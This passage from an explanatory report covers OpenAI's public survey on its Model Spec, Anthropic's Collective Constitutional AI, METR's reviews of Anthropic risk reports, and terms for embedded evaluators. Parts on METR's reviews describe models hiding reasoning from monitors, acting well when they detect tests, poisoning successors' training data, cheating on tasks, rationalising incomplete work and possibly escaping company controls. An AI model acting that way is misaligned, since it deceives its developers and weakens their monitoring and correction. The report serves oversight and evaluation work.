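The result also depends on whether the comparison uses one person's ranking or an average. In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues used participants' criteria to score new responses. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers first averaged everyone's rankings for a prompt, the same scores matched about 75% of the pairs. Averaging removes a lot of the disagreement between people, so the match rate rises without the model getting any better at pleasing a particular person.

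OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's interpretation of the Spec is not neutral. The Spec leaves much open, so different models may interpret it differently. For instance, its instruction to fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could lead to several rankings. The ranker had also learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. If so, some of the 80% agreement may be due to the model having already learned what people like.

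The breakdown by topic is probably more informative than the total. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### Two ways of drafting a rule

Someone has to infer a rule from a ranking of four answers. OpenAI tried two methods of doing this and focused on the topics where participants and the ranker differed most.

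In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording for the Spec. The ranker then ranked the responses again under the amended Spec, and the system kept the proposals that brought the new rankings closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI tried giving the reasoning model large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, and single conversations, which allowed closer analysis of details. The proposals from the two versions largely overlapped.

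In the other method, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But one person can read only so many explanations, and OpenAI expects this method to struggle as the number of participants grows.

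The automated method is partly circular because it uses the same ranker to identify the disagreement and to assess the remedy. Wording can pass this test by steering one model towards the right order, whether or not the participants would endorse it as a rule. The researcher's method avoids some of this circularity but depends more on one person's interpretation. OpenAI accepts that neither method can establish what people want the rule to be, and that finding out would mean going back to ask them about the proposed change and its effects.

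The research team sent the proposals to OpenAI's internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical constraints. Staff considered dangers that no participant could have seen in a single conversation, such as whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a massive scale. They also asked whether a model could reliably identify a user's intent. The researchers kept revising the proposals throughout the review.

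Internal review also gave the researchers their first chance to check the ranker's reading of the Spec against what OpenAI had meant. Some apparent conflicts between the public and the Spec may have turned out to be the ranker's misreadings. OpenAI distinguishes a *clarification*, where participants wanted something that the Spec's principles already supported but its wording left unclear, from a *change of principle*, where they wanted something that the principles ruled out. The company warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, especially those at the top.

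### What reached the Model Spec

OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, gives the old and new wording of one adopted change and explains why OpenAI did not adopt two others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of all three. The last column of this table comes from the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) released on October 27.

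| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Reason | Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Clarifies an existing rule | Contains the new wording |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individualised targeting on a large scale | Still prohibits it |
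| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research, product work and safeguards | Still prohibits it, with exceptions such as scientific and artistic contexts |

The adopted wording was the quickest to reach the Spec, which OpenAI updated on September 12 after publishing the survey on August 27. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the company's "Collective Alignment process" with several improvements in that update, so the political wording was probably not the only one. The October version also has an example in which a model should agree to write a paragraph criticising conversion therapy, with a note that pseudoscientific practices are open to critique. This example fits one of the gaps that the survey found and may have come from the survey.

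The political wording is part of a hard rule at the Spec's highest level, which OpenAI renamed from "Platform" to "Root" in the September update. The public can evidently affect the text of a top-level rule, although OpenAI regarded this change as a clarification. The old text already allowed general persuasive content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text adds that this permission holds for any politician, party or campaign. It is now clearer that a model may write a speech for a named candidate, and OpenAI did not have to give up any protection it wanted to keep. Its separate usage policies still prohibit political campaigning and the production of political messages at scale.

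The public and OpenAI did disagree about tailored persuasion. In an example from the October Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who cares about AI policy is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests, but it should not build a case around him personally. A flat refusal would also break the rules. OpenAI argues that if the model did what he asked, anyone could get a manipulative message by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

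Survey participants who saw only the father's request could reasonably prefer the personal answer, since he asked for it. OpenAI's reason for refusing concerns other people who might make the same request. Its decision to overrule the participants was defensible, but the survey had not given them a chance to consider that reason, and they might have agreed with it.

On October 14, seven weeks after OpenAI deferred the request for erotica, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow it for verified adults from December (eWeek, *OpenAI Eases Rules*, 2025). He presented the change as part of a policy to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, 2025). The Spec that OpenAI released two weeks later still prohibited models from writing erotica. OpenAI's notes on the next two Spec updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, do not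 mention relaxing that rule.

OpenAI was already considering a "grown-up mode" when the survey added evidence of demand for it, so it would be a mistake to credit the survey with Altman's announcement. OpenAI records in the Spec that many users and developers had supported such a mode after the Spec's first version came out in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to provide one. A review can look influential when it recommends what management already plans to do, which is one reason the share of proposals a company adopts is a poor guide to the public's power.

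The notes on the three Spec updates after September 2025 do not mention the survey process. The updates covered mental health, emotional reliance on AI, teenage users and false premises, among other things. In March 2026 OpenAI still said it was investing in collective alignment, and listed feedback forms and public critiques as other ways people had changed the Spec.

That month the company also released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that check whether models follow the Spec. A model could pass all of them while following a rule that most of the public dislikes. Hitzig and colleagues instead scored five models of the GPT-5 family against the participants' criteria, which they condensed to about four per prompt. The models generally met two of the four. An internal model that complied more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. Since the researchers did not compare models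 from before and after the Spec changed, the scores do not show whether the new wording affected anyone's conversations.

### Anthropic's experiment in 2023

Two years earlier, Anthropic tried a more direct method in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. At the time, it trained its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of short principles that a model used to judge and improve its own answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write an alternative constitution.

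Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The votes revealed two groups with different opinions, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. This kept some of the most contested questions out of the public constitution, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty.

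The researchers still had plenty of discretion. They screened out some statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest in the form that training required. The resulting constitution shared roughly half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's own, and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

Anthropic then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The two models performed about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. This part of the experiment went further than OpenAI's survey because it measured what happened when a model was trained on rules from the public.

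Neither of these research models replaced Claude. The documented effect on a released model came in March 2024 with Claude 3, when Anthropic added one principle from the public's constitution to its own. The principle was that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic reported in the model card that the addition had reduced stereotyping.

That line is still good evidence of influence, because its origin is clear and Anthropic reported a change in the model's behaviour as well as in the text. OpenAI's political wording can be traced just as clearly from survey to Spec, but there is no published measurement of its effect on the model. Anthropic's participants also had more control over the subject matter, since they could put new statements to a vote, whereas nobody else saw or rated the criteria that OpenAI's participants wrote.

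### How much weight a survey can bear

The best argument for surveys is that they reach people who would not otherwise be heard. Protests and feedback forms favour those who feel strongly enough to complain. In the same month as OpenAI's survey, users who objected to losing GPT-4o got it back within days. A survey can give equal weight to someone in Kenya who doesn't intend to post a complaint. OpenAI's survey covered 1,000 people in 19 countries, which is a lot given that only 4% of practitioners involved the public at all.

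OpenAI also hopes to make its rules more legitimate. It begins its account with the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and it published participants' responses for others to study. It also explained why it turned down popular requests, so outsiders can compare what people wanted with what they got, which change logs rarely allow.

The study's 1,000 participants provide less evidence than they might seem to, because only about 17 of them considered each prompt. They had to read English and had agreed to take part in a study. OpenAI describes the sample as small and subject to selection bias, and Hitzig and colleagues do not think it supports strong claims about people in general. A larger sample would reduce some of these problems, but the choice of prompts would still determine what participants could disagree about.

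More responses would not settle real conflicts of values either. When Hitzig and colleagues condensed the criteria for the prompt about hiring women, the final four included the legal warning and a challenge to the stereotype, but not the moral objection or the neutral tone. The shorter list is easier to use, but it doesn't show that participants wanted conflicting things. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values. This would preserve more of the disagreement, but the company would decide which differences deserve their own default.

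Participants judged each answer without having to weigh one principle against another. They could favour erotica for adults, for instance, without considering children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and says more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input. That is a fair reason for caution, but OpenAI designed the survey and later relied on considerations the survey left out, which gives it grounds to set aside any result it finds inconvenient.

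Delgado and colleagues describe an alternative in which small groups meet to hear evidence, argue about trade-offs and change their minds. This would cost more per person and reach fewer people, but it would make a refusal by OpenAI more informative. If participants had heard the case against tailored political persuasion and still wanted the model to offer it, OpenAI would be overruling a considered judgment. If they had been persuaded, the company's rule would have public support that it currently lacks.

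An easier improvement would be to show participants the draft rules. OpenAI lists not doing this among the survey's limitations and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what people meant. Contacting participants again was feasible, since 685 of the original group returned to rank additional responses in the follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues.

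## How outside reviewers test a company's risk report

Outside evaluators reviewing a risk report can read the company's draft, question its staff, and sometimes read the report again after the company has revised it. By contrast, the people OpenAI surveyed never saw the rules it drafted from their answers. The nonprofit METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and has published enough detail to show which of its objections led to changes.

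### How a review works

Anthropic sends METR a draft or published risk report, along with nonpublic material. METR then asks about any missing information. In early 2026, METR raised more than two dozen points about a single report, and Anthropic's staff answered in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document. Anthropic has also shown METR criticisms from an internal team that reviews the same reports.

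METR divides the argument in Anthropic's risk report into claims. For each claim, it asks whether Anthropic presents the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. METR can agree with a badly argued claim if it has other reasons to believe it.

METR also grades its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on some claim without affecting that conclusion, and a critical issue threatens the conclusion itself. METR rated no issue critical in its first three reviews.

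Anthropic sees METR's draft and may revise its own report in response. It also checks METR's text for confidential information, and in spring 2026 it had the right to veto publication. METR published its reviews in pairs that spring. The first review in each pair covered the report as METR originally received it, and the second took Anthropic's revisions into account. METR recommends that readers use the first, but they can compare the two to see what Anthropic fixed.

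| Review | Anthropic's view of the risk | METR's verdict | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, with doubts about hidden reasoning | Anthropic corrected a claim about its training and disclosed more |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Anthropic revised the text, and METR dropped nine objections |
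| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed, but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate | METR expected two corrections to the text |
| November 2026, automated research by the models of July 15 | Low | Agreed, but thought an early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed | Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, on other grounds |

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk all four times, so these cases can't show what Anthropic would do if METR decided a model was too dangerous. METR also published its reviews after the models were in use, too late to affect their release. The reviews could still influence the evidence Anthropic collected, the safeguards it used and how it trained later models.

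### The pilot review of October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is about the risk that a model will act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It argued that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

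METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic monitors that text for signs of bad intentions. But a model may not need to write down a simple thought to act on it. If training has penalised certain thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out. It may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, without ever mentioning it. METR considered all this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, but thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling it out.

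It therefore mattered whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and the company initially answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models.

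This change was substantive because METR's question led Anthropic to discover something about its own training. METR had also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and found it promising that the company suggested steps toward that for future models. If Anthropic took those steps, the review may have influenced how it trained later models.

At METR's request, Anthropic also added to its public report a summary of its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had withheld this evidence, and METR agreed that the details should stay private.

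An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were dropped. The count is only a rough measure of influence, since a missing explanation and a mistaken claim about training each count as one issue.

METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, in case those answers were misleading. By the time it published, it had interviewed one such employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

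### What changed in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic had a revised report ready on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers that revised version and lists the objections that METR dropped because of the revisions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. One of its two major objections concerned Anthropic's tests of whether the model had dangerous goals. These relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. METR expected models to recognise such scenarios as artificial, and thought it could learn little from the results unless Anthropic measured how often they did so and how it affected their behaviour.

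METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is loose because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. Even so, an assessment that missed minor misconduct could also have missed something worse.

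METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff, which METR did not think would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues, six minor ones and one that the two organizations had already partly settled in private. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, as the possible source of dangerous goals. METR pointed out that such goals could also arise earlier, while the model learns from huge quantities of text or from examples of good answers. The second significant issue was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR wanted claims that a test could, at least in principle, prove wrong.

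The minor issues were narrower. For example, Anthropic had argued that a human operator would probably notice if information that made models misbehave spread to hundreds of copies of Claude. METR accepted this for copies inside the company but not for copies that customers were using. Anthropic had also asserted, without explanation, that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data.

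All nine objections were about how Anthropic had argued or described its case. METR had also recommended changes in practice. It wanted Anthropic to expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to closer to 100%. It also suggested using several different models to check training tasks for incentives to seek power, ideally with people verifying the results. The list of resolved issues includes neither recommendation.

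One of the objections METR dropped shows that a company can improve its risk report without changing the model. Anthropic had written that it knew of no case in which a model appeared to actively hide something from a monitor that could read its reasoning. METR replied that Opus 4.6 often rationalised incomplete work, for instance by calling a problem "expected" or "directionally correct". METR dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the report, but kept the behaviour in its list of clearly misaligned conduct.

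Information left out of the public report eased some of METR's other concerns. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic also had people do a basic check of those tasks, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

Anthropic disclosed that a test of how well models complete suspicious side tasks without being noticed had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

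In its summary of the original review, METR acknowledges that its confidence depended partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR relied even more on outside experience in its next review.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed the danger of a model automating scientific research. It argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to show its limits, so the company based this claim primarily on asking 16 employees.

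The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Eleven employees said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

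METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Anthropic had privately told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

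METR had also got this wrong in March, when it wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. It discovered the mistake only after Anthropic gave it more detail about the follow-up for the May review. An outside reviewer who sees only a company's summary of its evidence can easily repeat the company's errors.

But correcting the count would not have fixed the survey, because its least worrying answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer straight away, Anthropic could not have told whether they each thought the chance was 1% or 45%, and a 45% chance would be hard to reconcile with a very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

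The survey was also likely to bias people towards reassuring answers. Its title mentioned the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on these employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that employees could answer accurately, since its own experiments on software developers had shown that people are bad at estimating how AI affects their work.

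METR had a broader objection that did not depend on the survey. Ruling out full automation was not enough to rule out the danger, because a model could greatly accelerate AI progress without replacing researchers entirely. People might still choose the overall direction while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

In the summary of its original review, METR writes that Anthropic's report does not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

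This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, since many people would have liked to automate their research with it. But much of it came from months of public use after the release, and anyone deciding in February whether the model was safe to release would have had the survey but not those months of use. METR confirmed that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but not that Anthropic had enough evidence for it at the time. Anthropic had some better evidence that it left out of the report, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed outside evidence to be convinced.

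METR gave Anthropic both versions of its review on April 27. In the updated version, it dropped one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording by acknowledging the missing answer and specifying that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. METR kept its other objections to the survey, and its verdict that the evidence was inadequate, because only better evidence could resolve them.

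METR had suggested that Anthropic look for earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency or in research spending. In its August report, Anthropic cited leading indicators of how much AI was speeding up its progress. METR may have encouraged this, but in February Anthropic was already monitoring how fast its models were improving.

METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither document covered.

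### Two checks before release

METR examined two later models before Anthropic deployed them. This was early enough to affect a release, but METR had less information to work with.

The first review was of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to its abilities, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that it needed more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results were consistent with roughly normal progress, as was the small amount of information Anthropic had shared.

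In its September review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

By comparison, METR had taken 52 days to review the automated research section of the February report, from receiving the extra evidence to delivering its reviews. Anthropic's rules allow 30 days for required external reviews, and a review on that scale would be hard to complete in that time. Neither of the two quick checks is known to have changed Anthropic's release plans, though METR did not conclude in either that the model was too dangerous to deploy.

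### Low risk and a possible warning sign

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but was noticeably less confident because models had surpassed what its best tests could measure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code for Anthropic's production software.

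METR reviewed two sections of the report at very different depths. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. After feedback from Anthropic, they made minor changes, mostly to the wording, but changed none of their conclusions.

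METR's review of the automated research section used much more private evidence. METR agreed that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These judgments are compatible because the threshold concerns the speed of progress. Models can help double that speed without being able to cause a catastrophe themselves. The greater danger may come from their successors, which could arrive before the company has prepared adequate safeguards.

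Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Anthropic described the acceleration as "less than two". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's phrase accurately described its central estimate, but it would have been just as accurate if the figure had been 1.2, so readers could not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

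A gap of 0.03 is also far too small to show whether the true figure is above or below two. According to Brinsa, a similar measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Even a figure clearly above two would not have been enough to cross the threshold, because automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Zinner recounts that Anthropic was fairly confident its 2025 speedup had come from other causes, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then. Two people could therefore agree on how fast the models were improving but disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

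Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. METR objected to how Anthropic had reported a close judgment. This reporting matters more for an early warning than for most measurements, because a company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded from what METR published that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted report. Her case rests on evidence up to October. By then, Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their previous rate for a year, and METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had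 continued. Anthropic's conclusion was about July, so it and Cotra could both be right.

Zvi criticizes Anthropic's reasoning in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writing that the company concedes versions of his objections at several points but does not change its conclusions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, replied on X to METR's findings. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In the remarks Brinsa reports, McCandlish does not address METR's objection to the phrase "less than a factor of 2".

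Anthropic changed its share offering filings more than its public reply. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, when it declared the threshold met, it also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

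METR's access to Anthropic's data ended on October 29 and METR published its review on November 5, so its work could have influenced these changes. But Anthropic had the same data, and it based its decision partly on future models, so it did not concede that the July models had crossed the threshold. The company said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would publish further reports.

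## What evaluators working inside a company may see and publish

METR could object to Anthropic's phrase "less than a factor of 2" because Anthropic had shown METR the private version of the risk report. This access was part of a larger assessment, in which METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and questioning its researchers. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced terms for embedded evaluators. The terms cover both what evaluators may see and what they may publish, and a company can be more permissive about one than the other.

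### Before evaluators moved in

Outside evaluators used to work mostly on finished models, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing only at that stage misses some of the worst dangers. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. A company's staff may use a model long before the public can, and in that time a misaligned model could escape the company's controls or tamper with its successor. Other risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs, and nobody can check those by testing the model.

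Contracts also limited what evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that assessors signed nondisclosure agreements and that the company reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One sample contract clause treated an assessor's own work on an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information.

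Outside assessors could still influence a company's safety testing under those terms. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked assessors to review its method for estimating the most harm a malicious user could do by retraining them. OpenAI changed its final method in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

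The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* likewise decided what METR could disclose of their non-public information. As late as October, Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expected METR's future work to be done under different terms.

In September, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment during and after training. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

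### What each company agreed to

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a METR team. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be accountable to the public but could not publish everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore look at the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

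METR's six-person team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), which the French site Begeek described as limited exceptions for sensitive information in *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

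OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms of each organisation's agreement in more detail.

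| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each project |
| Scope | Safety commitments, incidents, and alignment during and after training | A separate topic for each evaluator |
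| Payment | No fee, but free use of models | No fee for Transluce, but OpenAI pays for computing |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it | Disclosure rules and cooling-off periods; OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it |
| Disputes | METR can tell readers if redactions affected its findings | Transluce can go to executives, then a board committee, and can also tell readers |
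| Ending | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilots expire, and OpenAI must agree to any further work |

OpenAI gives narrower access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models and their raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests, and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. This should make it harder for OpenAI to refuse, since readers will know which questions Transluce wanted to pursue.

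Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI says they fulfill the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, a weaker standard. Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's silence about the September pledge as a sign that the company may be backing away from it.

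Each of the four evaluators will study a different subject. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests catch behaviours such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that scores it.

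Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs and report its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may well help make the models safer, but its role is closer to a supplier's than a reviewer's.

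### Who controls the final text

Transluce has editorial control over its report, a change from a year earlier, when OpenAI required approval. But OpenAI sees the report first and can ask evaluators to redact intellectual property and other non-public information or to delay publication.

Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will have access to at least one. This prevents it from publicly discussing the risks that most led Apollo to embed evaluators, since Apollo argued that some of the worst risks arise inside the company before release. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will know if it finds something alarming in an internal model, though the public may not. Apollo has more freedom to publish, since one of its two planned public reports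 will cover internal deployment.

Apollo cannot publish information from interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark that turns out to be wrong. It could also discourage candour, since the same conditions apply to an employee's criticism of the company.

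Apollo did get one useful protection, which is that OpenAI cannot ask it to remove information simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may still ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. The two motives could be hard to tell apart, because a company's most embarrassing evidence is often also confidential.

Apollo Research calls the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. As of early December, none of the four evaluators had published results from these pilots. METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of how useful such a right is.

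### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

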